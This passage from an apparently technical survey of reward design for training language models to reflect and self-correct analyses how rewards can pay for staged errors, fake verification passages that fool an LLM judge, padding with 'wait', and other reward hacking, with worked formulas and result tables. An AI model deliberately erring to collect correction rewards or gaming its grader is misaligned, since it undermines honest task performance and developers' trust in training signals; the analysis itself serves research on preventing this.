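| 3–5 | Stays vague, repeats the same faulty logic, or finds an error without fixing it |
| 6–8 | Finds an error and fixes it |
| 9–10 | Verifies the answer by a different method, or finds a shortcut that simplifies the problem |

Wang and colleagues describe the lower principles as prerequisites for the higher ones, so failing any lower one would limit the score. The judge's instructions set only one firm limit, which is that a reflection that fails on truthfulness can score no more than 2. Whether the other prerequisites are enforced depends on how the judge applies the score bands.

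Even the truthfulness gate depends on how well the judge can do mathematics. The prompt includes the question and the rollout but no reference answer, so the judge has to work out whether each step in a competition problem is correct. If it misses an error, it can give a high score to a reflection that confirms the wrong step as correct.

The easiest honest way to get a top score is to solve the problem correctly and then add a short second derivation. A passage that only resembles a second derivation would earn the same score if the judge accepted it. A model could also make a small arithmetic slip on purpose, write "wait" and correct it, which fits the description for 6 to 8 points. The rubric has no band for a solution that needed no correction, so it gives the model little reason to avoid such slips. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the trained models fooled the judge, but they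 warn that a model may become overcautious and try to correct valid steps.

The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests and GPQA, with 16 samples per problem.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning on critiques | After RLERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 61.7% | 65.1% |

RLERR's reward combines the judge's score with a score for the correct answer, in unreported proportions. Reinforcement learning on correct answers alone might have produced some of this improvement. To separate the effects of the two scores, Wang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on each one alone. Both versions levelled off at 42 to 44 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, while the combined reward peaked near 49 percent. But in the results table, the RLERR model scores 44.2 percent on the same test,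 barely above that range. The peak may be a high point on a noisy curve, so the benefit of the judge's score is uncertain.

A separate test gives better evidence that the reflections improved. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, answered the AIME 2024 problems and got 7 of 30 right (23.3 percent). Different versions of the 7B model then critiqued and revised those answers.

| Version of the 7B model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Correct after revision |
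|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 6 of 30 |
| After fine-tuning on critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 of 30 |
| After RLERR | 9 | 1 | 15 of 30 |

The original version could already solve 55.6 percent of the problems by itself, yet it made the other model's answers worse. Training raised its own accuracy to 63.1 percent, a much smaller change than the rise from 6 to 15 correct revisions, so the improvement did not come from solving more problems alone.

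### Reflections that only confirm

All three kinds of reward are based on the assumption that reflective text tends to accompany better answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often a reflection changes the answer. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every point where a rollout arrived at a possible answer, and they counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Human checkers agreed with 94 percent of a sample of 426 marked answers.

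More than 90 percent of the reflections left the answer unchanged, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 percent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a check would be more useful.

These figures understate what reflection can do, because many first answers were already correct and left nothing to fix. The method also doesn't count errors that a model catches before its first answer.

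Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed text instead of classifying it. They cut off the original 7B model's reasoning where a larger model judged that it had first reached an answer, then made it answer immediately. This saved 24 percent of the tokens and left accuracy about the same, at 80.6 percent compared with 80.4 percent without the cut. Cutting at the first sentence that began with a reflection word reduced accuracy to 38.7 percent, because these words also appear in the middle of unfinished derivations. A count of reflection words therefore includes both useful changes of direction and repeated checks of a finished answer.

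Reflection words are also more common in wrong responses. Wang and colleagues report that before training, the 7B model answered 55.6 percent of AIME 2024 problems correctly, but only 26 percent of its reflection words were in correct responses. The average wrong response therefore had about 3.6 times as many reflection words as the average correct one. After RLERR, the ratio was about 1.7. Hard problems probably cause both more errors and more reflection, so the ratio does not show that reflection is harmful. Wang and colleagues use the share of reflection words in correct responses to measure effective reflection, but a model could raise that share by adding needless checks to answers that were already right.

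*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, often check their work after giving an answer, but mostly by repeating their earlier reasoning. The paper distinguishes noticing a problem, which is mainly what current models do, from identifying its cause. In a geometry example, the model notices that its result contradicts the area given in the question, then finds the source of the contradiction, which helps it change its strategy.

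Repetition is also a problem outside mathematics tests with a single correct answer. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave models an open-ended task and asked them to reflect on their failures. The models' pass rates rose, but about 85 percent of the reflection attempts repeated the same type of failure. Models marketed as reasoning models gained no more than the others.

### Where reflection helps

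Reflective text can be useful for training even if it rarely corrects anything. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on correct solutions cut off at different points, from after the first answer to after the sixth. Each version of the data contained 28 million tokens, so the version with the most reflection covered about half as many questions as the one with the least (3,405 instead of 6,754). Models trained on the most reflection were still 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra text exposes the model to several ways to solve the same problem.

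Explicitly asking for richer reflection can also help. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* examines 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ failed to correct a wrong answer, and finds that doing so can fix some of these failures.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, changed how much a model reflects by adjusting its internal activations, without training it. They recorded the activations just before the model wrote "wait" and at similar points where no reflection followed. The average difference between the two is a direction they could strengthen or weaken while the model was writing. They compared this method with a cruder one that appends "wait" when a response ends early, which forces the model to continue. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, averaged over five runs, with the average response length in tokens.

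| Model | Unchanged | "Wait" appended | Reflection direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8% (1,294) | 46.0% (3,986) | 56.8% (2,671) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.0% (1,613) | 40.1% (3,771) | 57.7% (2,887) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.7% (3,585) | 93.1% (7,111) | 93.5% (8,959) |

Strengthening the direction raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points in the two models without special training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-7B, which already reflected often, gained less than a point, while its responses more than doubled in length. On GPQA, however, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 16.2 to 14.8 percent, and in a smaller DeepSeek model, strengthening the direction too much reduced accuracy on MATH-500.

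Zhu and colleagues also found that the direction was very different from the model's representation of the word "wait". This fits the results for Llama, where appending the word more than doubled response length and lowered accuracy by almost 4 points. A reward that counts "wait" would also credit the appended words.

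## Rewarding what a reflection changes

A reward can depend on how the agent's answer changes after a reflection, rather than on the reflection's wording. Writing "wait" into a finished solution then earns nothing unless the answer improves. But the agent also produces the first answer, and a wrong one leaves more room for improvement than a right one. Such a reward can therefore encourage staged errors, avoidable mistakes that training makes more likely because correcting them earns more reward than answering correctly the first time.

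### A bonus for improvement

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite problem, a model that never corrects itself. Its method, SCoRe, trains a model on two attempts at each problem. Between attempts, the model reads an instruction saying that there might be an error in its solution. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong, so the model has to work out whether anything needs fixing.

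Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly answered 52.6 percent of 500 problems from MATH on its first attempt, but only 41.4 percent on its second. The second attempt fixed a wrong answer on 4.6 percent of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8 percent.

Kumar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning with a reward for the second answer alone. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, because the model soon stopped changing its answer. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to correct errors or by giving its best answer first and repeating it. The reward favours neither strategy, and the model settled on the second, which the paper calls behaviour collapse. Supervised fine-tuning on example corrections gave a similar result. The best of four fine-tuned versions gained 1.8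 points between attempts, and another never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

SCoRe trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and strongly penalises any drift in the first answers from those of the original model. This stops the model from improving its second answer simply by improving its first. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. With r₁ and r₂ as the scores of the two answers, each 0 or 1, the total is

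$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

If α is greater than 1, the coefficient of r₁ is negative, so a correct first answer lowers the total. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which makes the coefficients −9 and 11. The table shows the totals, the advantages they would give in a GRPO group with one rollout of each kind, and the rewards that SCoRe assigns to each answer.

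| First answer | Second answer | Total | GRPO advantage | SCoRe's reward for the first answer | SCoRe's reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | +0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 11 | +1.41 | 0 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −9 | −1.41 | 1 | −10 |

If a developer used this total in standard GRPO, it would also apply to the tokens of the first answer. A model that could answer correctly both times would then get a higher average reward by getting the first answer wrong, as long as it corrected the error more than 2 times in 11.

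The bonus looks like the potential-based bonuses described earlier, with α times the score as the potential. A true potential-based bonus would also add α × r₁ when the first answer arrives, cancelling the later deduction, but SCoRe's formula omits this term.

SCoRe avoids the incentive by crediting each answer only with its own immediate reward. The tokens of the first answer get r₁, and the bonus affects only the second answer. In terms of the discount factor γ, the credit for the first answer is

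$$r_1 + \gamma\big[r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)\big] = (1-\gamma\alpha)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

The coefficient of r₁ is negative only if γα exceeds 1. SCoRe sets γ to 0, so the coefficient is 1. Kumar and colleagues also tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.2, and the model again stopped correcting itself. They do not report a run with γ = 0.8 and α = 10, where the coefficient would be −7.

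Under this formula, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right (1 instead of −10) or wrong (11 instead of 0). The deduction for r₁ is fixed before the model writes the second answer, so over many samples its effect on the update averages out to zero. On average, the bonus therefore has the same effect as giving the second answer a weight of 11, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress.

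The next table shows accuracy on the MATH problems after training.

| Version | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Trained on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

First answers were equally accurate with and without the bonus, so there is no sign of staged errors. Second answers were 1.8 points more accurate with the bonus, a difference of nine problems out of 500, but this could be chance because each version has only one score.

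Most of the gain between attempts came from leaving correct answers alone. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8 to 1.4 percent, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent. Corrections increased more in programming. On the HumanEval test, with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of fixed answers rose from 7.9 percent before training to 15.2 percent after it. First-answer accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of only two problems.

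### Separate values for each outcome

*SRPO* uses GRPO, so it gives one total to the whole response and cannot protect the first answer through separate credit. Its models, versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 32 billion parameters, write a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. The reward has four parts:

| Part | What earns it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reasoning inside the required tags | 0.5 |
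| Task | Correct first solution | 0.5 |
| Effectiveness | Depends on both solutions | −0.25 to 0.5 |
| Reflection format | Reflection inside its own tags | 0.25 |
| Length | Response close to a target length | Up to 0.1 |

The length part is

$$0.1 \times \left[\exp\left(-\frac{|L - T_{\text{target}}|}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{target}}}\right)\right]^2$$

where L is the length of the whole response. The target is twice the length of the original solution, and T_max is 2.5 times that length. A response at the target earns 0.1, one at T_max earns 0.014, and one that stops after the first solution earns 0.002. Although *SRPO* presents this as a reward for brevity, it is highest when the reflection and second solution together are as long as the first solution.

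The value of the effectiveness part depends on which solutions are right and which are wrong. The totals below assume full marks for both format checks and for length, which add up to 0.85.

| First solution | Second solution | Effectiveness | Credit for the first solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.60 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
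| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

The effectiveness part alone rewards a staged error, since fixing a wrong solution earns 0.25 more than keeping a right one. But a wrong first solution also loses the 0.5 from the task part, so staging an error lowers the total reward by 0.25.

The four effectiveness values are equal to 0.5r₂ − 0.25r₁. Adding the 0.5r₁ from the task part gives 0.25r₁ + 0.5r₂, so the scheme in effect scores the two solutions separately, with the second worth twice as much. If a designer reduced the task part's coefficient from 0.5 to below 0.25, an agent would score higher by deliberately getting the first solution wrong and then correcting it than by getting both right.

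The ablations use the 7B model and remove one component at a time. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of reasoning about images.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4% |
| Standard GRPO | 49.8% |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking | 50.3% |
| *SRPO* | 53.5% |
| Without the length part | 53.1% |
| Without the effectiveness part | 52.0% |
| Without fine-tuning on reflections | 51.2% |
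| Fine-tuning on reflections only | 46.6% |

Removing the effectiveness part lowered performance by 1.5 points. But the task part checks only the first solution, so this version got no reward for a correct second solution. The drop therefore measures the value of scoring the second solution at all. A fairer test of comparing the two solutions would replace the effectiveness part with a reward that depends only on whether the second solution is correct.

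The fine-tuning stage could also teach staged errors. It uses about 10,000 examples, each with a first response from the model, a reflection by a larger model and the correct answer. About 70 percent of the first responses are wrong, and the published training formula covers the whole example, so the model learns to reproduce the wrong responses as well as the corrections. Fine-tuning alone raised average accuracy from 44.4 to 46.6 percent, so any harm from this was smaller than the gain.

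### Paying only for the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, removed the first answer from the update altogether. Their training procedure at the AI company Writer has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the result. If the attempt succeeds, the process stops.
2. If it fails, the model reads that it failed and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
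3. The model tries again with the explanation in its context.
4. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the explanation. All other tokens get an advantage of zero, including those of the successful answer.

The aim was to teach the model to reflect in general, without training it on the answers to a particular task. Unlike SCoRe, the method signals to the model when an attempt has failed, so every retry needs a checker, including after training.

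The main test was function calling, where the model has to choose the right tool and give every parameter the right value. The table shows accuracy on 12,000 test requests. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the share of failed first tries that the second try fixed.

| Model | First try, before | Second try, before | First try, after | Second try, after | Failures fixed |
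|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 32.6% | 34.8% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 3% → 8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 47.5% | 50.2% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 5% → 7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% | 70.9% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 17% → 20% |

After training, the 7B model outperformed an untrained 72B model from the same family, which reached 76.6 percent on its second try.

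Most of the improvement came on the first try, although training never rewarded the tokens in that try. First-try accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points, while the gain from a retry rose only from 3.5 to 4.7 points. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice in reflection improves reasoning in general. The model may instead have learned the task through its reflections, since the reward doesn't prevent it from writing the corrected call there. The 1.5B model's errors fit either account. On first tries, its wrong-tool errors fell from 33.9 to 21.3 percent and its format errors from 8.2 to 4.8 percent, but its parameter errors stayed at 25.3 percent.

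The reward does not directly encourage the model to fail first, because the first attempt's tokens get zero advantage. To save computing time, Bensal and colleagues collected failures from each model before training and used only those, so the model could not influence the first attempts in these experiments. If the model made its first attempts during training, it would still have no direct incentive to fail, but training on reflections could change those attempts indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.

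The update has to be limited to the reflection. If the reward applied to the whole rollout, a correct first answer would get 0 and a failure followed by a success would get 1. The model could then get a reward only when its first answer was wrong, which would encourage it to make mistakes on purpose.

Another possible drawback of collecting failures in advance is that the model changes during training, so the recorded mistakes may no longer match the ones it makes. Kumar and colleagues saw this problem in supervised fine-tuning, where a model became better at correcting a fixed set of answers but worse at correcting its own. Bensal and colleagues' models did improve on their own first attempts, although Llama-3.2-3B failed to learn self-correction for function calling.

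### Putting corrections into the first answer

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses successful corrections to improve the model's first attempts. Its method, ERL, also lets the model reflect and retry after a failure, but it updates all three pieces of text. The first attempt gets its own reward, r₁, while the reflection and the second attempt both get r₂. ERL then trains the model to write each rewarded second attempt from the original question alone.

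Under these rules, a staged error lowers the first attempt's reward, and the further step makes the model more likely to give the corrected answer first. The model also needs no feedback or reflection after training.

Shi and colleagues tested ERL on two games and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The games were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The agent had to discover the rules of both games itself. The table compares ERL with standard GRPO training, which used a similar amount of computation, and with a version of ERL in which the agent retries after seeing its first attempt but writes no reflection. Scores are average rewards from 0 to 1.

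| Model | Task | Standard training | ERL | ERL without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B | FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B | HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

ERL beat standard training in all six comparisons, and removing the reflection lowered the score each time. The largest gains were in the games, where feedback on a failed attempt can reveal a rule the agent did not know. Each game had only 100 test layouts, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

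ERL has the model reflect only if the first attempt gets less than the full reward. In early experiments the model reflected after every attempt, and Shi and colleagues observed reward hacking. Some reflections on successful attempts contained shortcuts that guaranteed success on the same example but did not help with others. Rewarding the second attempt's score had given the model an incentive to pass on a solution that already worked.

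ERL rewards a reflection with the second answer's score, r₂, regardless of the first answer's score, r₁, so the reward does not measure improvement. This makes no difference in the games, where the model retries only after scoring 0. But HotpotQA gives partial credit. If the first answer scores 0.8 and the second scores 0.4, the reflection still gets 0.4, and the model learns to give the worse answer directly.

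### A discount for each resubmission

A search agent can also receive its score during the rollout and decide what to do next. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *WebSeer*, gave their agent a tool for submitting answers. After each submission during training, the system returns the answer's F1 score as text, and if the score is below a threshold, the agent can search further and submit again. The reward is

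$$R = r\,\delta^{T} - \text{length penalty}$$

where r is the answer's score, T is the number of submissions and δ is a discount of at most 1. The length penalty rises from 0 to 1 as the output exceeds a set limit.

With a δ of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, a correct first submission earns 0.9 and a correct second one earns 0.81. A staged error therefore reduces the reward by a tenth. If δ were 1, which the published range allows, a staged error would leave the reward unchanged.

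The feedback creates a different incentive, which is to test guesses. In the fragrance example, an agent that submits "McComb" would learn from its F1 of 0.67 that the answer is partly right. If it then submits "McComb, Mississippi", its reward rises from 0.60 to 0.81. With a mild discount, guessing could replace careful checking, although the agent gets only one submission in the final tests.

The results do not suggest that this happened. He and colleagues compared their 14-billion-parameter agent with a version that could submit only once per rollout during reinforcement learning.

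| Submissions allowed in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA tool calls | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | 70.9% | 7.9 | 78.9% | 8.6 |
| One | 67.3% | 7.4 | 76.0% | 6.2 |

The agent trained with several submissions used more tools in the tests, where guessing could not help it. Its accuracy was about three points higher, but with 512 questions per test and one run of each version, that difference could be due to chance. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained little from reinforcement learning and became unstable, repeating text and writing tool calls that the system could not read.

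### Reflection without a correct answer

Creative writing has no correct answer to compare before and after a reflection. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, instead used a reference text and measured how probable the model finds it at each point in its reasoning. A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think" and raises the log-probability of the reference. With n as the number of productive reflections, the reflection score is

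$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \tanh\left(\frac{n}{2}\right)$$

The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off. One productive reflection scores 0.46, two score a total of 0.76, four score 0.96, and further ones add almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues chose this cap to discourage long, repetitive reasoning.

The formula doesn't penalize steps that make the reference less probable, so a model can earn credit by leaving a good line of thought and returning to it, as in this invented example.

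| Step | Log-probability of the reference | Productive reflections so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | 0 |
| Outlines a story | −90 | 0 |
| Drifts to an unrelated plot | −95 | 0 |
| "But", returns to the outline | −90 | 1 |
| Drifts again | −95 | 1 |
| "Wait", returns to the outline | −90 | 2 |

The detours earn a reward of 0.76, while a model that stops after the outline earns 0 and ends at the same log-probability. The same problem arose with the simulated cyclist that collected a bonus for riding in circles. Adding up all the changes, including the drops, would give both traces the same score. The cap limits how many detours are worthwhile, but the first ones add the most reward.

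Jiang and colleagues count increases in probability instead of measuring their size, so that small fluctuations do not distort the reward. But a tiny random increase then counts as much as one produced by a real insight, so a meaningless "wait" could earn credit about half the time.

The total reward combines the reflection score with a rank from 0 to 1. The rank compares the reference's log-probability after the complete response with its log-probability after other responses to the same prompt. In the published setting, the reflection score has a weight of 0.7 and the rank 0.3. A single productive reflection adds 0.32, slightly more than the 0.3 a response gains by moving from last place to first.

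The table shows how each part affected Qwen3-8B on four writing tests, all graded by language models.

| Reward | HelloBench, completion | HelloBench, generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 38.7 | 42.0 | 71.9 | 76.6 |
| Both parts | 38.9 | 49.8 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Reflection only | 33.7 | 46.6 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| Rank only | 38.9 | 41.6 | 71.3 | 77.2 |

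When trained with the reflection score alone, the model did worse on two of the tests than it had before reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that such a reward can encourage superficial overthinking. The combined reward produced the best or nearly the best score on every test, but its largest gain was on the generation test, where the reported standard deviations are about 10 points. Training also lasted only 26 steps, which gave the model little time to learn to exploit the formula.

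### Which designs pay for a staged error

The middle column of the table follows from the reward formulas and how each method assigns credit. The last column gives the experimental results.

| Design | Effect of a staged error (derived) | Result of training (observed) |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe's total shared by the whole rollout | **Pays:** the total rises from 2 to 11 | No reported run with α = 10 |
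| SCoRe as Kumar and colleagues trained it | Does not pay: the first answer's reward falls from 1 to 0 | First-answer accuracy was 60.0% with and without the bonus |
| *SRPO* | Does not pay: the total falls by 0.25 | Overall accuracy rose |
| Reflection-only reward, Bensal and colleagues | Neutral: the first attempt gets no update | First-try accuracy rose in all four function-calling models |
| ERL, Shi and colleagues | Does not pay: the first attempt's reward falls from 1 to 0 | Scores rose in all six comparisons |
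| Resubmission discount, He and colleagues | Does not pay: each wrong submission multiplies the reward by δ | Single-submission accuracy rose by about three points |
| Productive-reflection count, Jiang and colleagues | **Pays:** one detour and return can add 0.32 | The reflection score alone lowered two of four test scores |

The experiments give only indirect evidence about staged errors. If a model learned to stage errors, its first answers would become less accurate while its final answers improved or stayed the same. The published comparisons for *SRPO* cannot show this because they report a single accuracy score per response. For a reward like the one in *OPERA*, a direct test would also have to measure how often the reference becomes less probable just before a rewarded reflection.

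## Adding the terms and turning them into a training signal

The weights in a reward formula set how many points each term is worth. GRPO adds up each rollout's points, subtracts the mean total for all rollouts on the same question, divides the difference by the standard deviation of those totals, and trains on the result. The division can change how much a term counts, and in some groups it cancels the weight.

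### A weight that cancels out

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a hard question. No answer is correct, but two rollouts have the right format. Correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.1, so two rollouts score 0.1 and six score 0. GRPO turns these scores into advantages:

1. The mean is 0.2 / 8 = 0.025.
2. The standard deviation is 0.1 × √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.0433.
3. Each formatted rollout gets (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 = +1.73.
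4. Each of the other six gets (0 − 0.025) / 0.0433 = −0.58.

If the designer cuts the format weight to 0.01, the rewards, the mean and the standard deviation all become ten times smaller. The formatted rollouts still get 0.0075 / 0.00433 = +1.73.

Li and colleagues give the general rule. When the totals in a group take only two values, and K of the n rollouts have the higher one, the advantages are

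$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{n-K}}$$

Neither formula includes the gap between the two values, so two well-formatted wrong answers out of eight are reinforced as strongly as two correct answers out of eight would be. Because the update covers every token the model wrote, it also makes the faulty reasoning in the two wrong rollouts more likely.

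In practice the cancellation is not quite complete, because training code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001. With that constant, a format weight of 0.01 gives an advantage of 1.69 instead of 1.73, and a weight of 0.001 gives 1.41. Halving the advantage would require a weight of about 0.0002.

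The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. In the second group below, one rollout is correct and well formatted, one is wrong but well formatted, and six are neither correct nor well formatted.

| Group | Rollout | Advantage, format weight 0.1 | Advantage, format weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | Wrong, formatted | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| None correct | Wrong, unformatted | −0.58 | −0.58 |
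| One correct | Correct, formatted | +2.63 | +2.65 |
| One correct | Wrong, formatted | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| One correct | Wrong, unformatted | −0.42 | −0.38 |

When a group contains a correct answer, the smaller format weight narrows the gap between formatted and unformatted wrong answers from 0.28 to 0.03, as the designer intended, but in a group with no correct answer the gap stays at 2.31. At a success rate of 10 percent, 43 percent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with 0.4 percent at a success rate of 50 percent. A small format weight therefore gives the least protection at the cold start, when the agent rarely succeeds.

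The same thing happens on very easy questions. If all eight answers are correct and one rollout breaks the format, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever the format weight is.

### Different scores, same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a related problem using a group of two rollouts and two equally weighted terms, each worth 0 or 1. The table applies this example to correctness and format. Its last column shows the effect of the paper's proposed remedy, which is to normalise each term separately before adding them.

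| First rollout | Second rollout | Totals | GRPO advantages | Advantages with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Format only | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Neither | Correct and formatted | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Format only | Correct and formatted | 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Correct only | Format only | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

(The paper's own figures are 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2, because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, with n − 1 in place of n.)

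With two rollouts, GRPO's update depends only on which one scored higher, so a rollout that earns both terms gets no stronger update than one that earns format alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that it should get a stronger one because it did better on both terms. Normalising each term separately doubles its advantage.

In the last row, one rollout has the right answer and the other only the right format, yet neither method gives the correct one a higher advantage. Separate normalisation with equal weights also fails to break the tie in a group of three where two rollouts earn the first term and the third earns the second, although the paper suggests that it would. The first term gives advantages of +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second gives the opposite values, so the sums are zero. Li and colleagues prove that this cancellation occurs in a group of any size if every rollout earns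 exactly one of the two terms. Giving correctness a larger weight after the normalisation breaks the tie.

GRPO produces more distinct advantages in larger groups, but Liu, Dong and colleagues count many more with separate normalisation. *LightningRL* (2026) measures the loss of detail as the share of pairs within a group whose advantages are almost equal, and finds that separate normalisation reduces this share substantially. More distinct advantages help training only if the differences between them reflect what the designer wants.

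### Normalising each term separately

Before NVIDIA's paper, *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proposed normalising each term separately to stop terms with widely varying scores from dominating the update. If the terms are uncorrelated, the correlation between a term and the GRPO advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total. In the paper's simulation, two terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5 had correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. After separate normalisation, both correlations would be 0.71.

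The two methods share their first step:

1. For each term, subtract the group's mean score on that term and divide by the group's standard deviation on that term. If every rollout has the same score, the term contributes zero.
2. Add the results. MO-GRPO adds them as they are and stops here. GDPO can multiply each one by a weight first.
3. In GDPO, subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, which covers many questions, and divide by their standard deviation.

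With k indexing the terms, the sum for rollout *i* in GDPO is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

The third step keeps the updates from growing as designers add terms. When Liu, Dong and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

Ichihara and colleagues tested their method on translation from English into Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show what can happen when one term dominates. The last column shows how each translation compared with the original model's, as judged by a language model.

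| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its translations was a plain English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly. It also had the highest preference rate with the other two models that Ichihara and colleagues trained on this task.

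MO-GRPO presents its freedom from manual tuning as an advantage, but the method also prevents the designer from setting priorities through the reward scores. Multiplying the format score by 0.1, 0.01 or 10 changes nothing, because the first step divides the multiplier out. In the example with eight wrong answers, the two formatted rollouts would still get +1.73.

GDPO applies the weight after that division, so the division doesn't cancel it. Before the batch step, the formatted rollouts get an advantage of 0.17 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.017 with a weight of 0.01. The batch step divides the advantages for every question by the same number, so the format signal stays small next to the correctness signal from other questions. But if a batch has no differences in correctness, format is the only source of variation, and the batch step cancels its weight just as GRPO does. Even a weight that isn't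 canceled may have little influence on what the model learns, as Liu, Dong and colleagues found with a term for response length.

### The cost of a rare format error

Normalising each term separately enlarges rare differences. If seven of eight rollouts have the correct format, the mean format score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each correctly formatted rollout gets 0.125 / 0.331 = +0.38, and the incorrect one gets −0.875 / 0.331 = −2.65. In a group of sixteen, a single error would get −3.87.

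Suppose four of the eight answers are correct and one of those four has the format error. The table shows the combined advantages, calculated without GDPO's batch step.

| Rollout | GRPO, equal weights | Separate, equal weights | GRPO, weights 1 and 0.1 | Separate, weights 1 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
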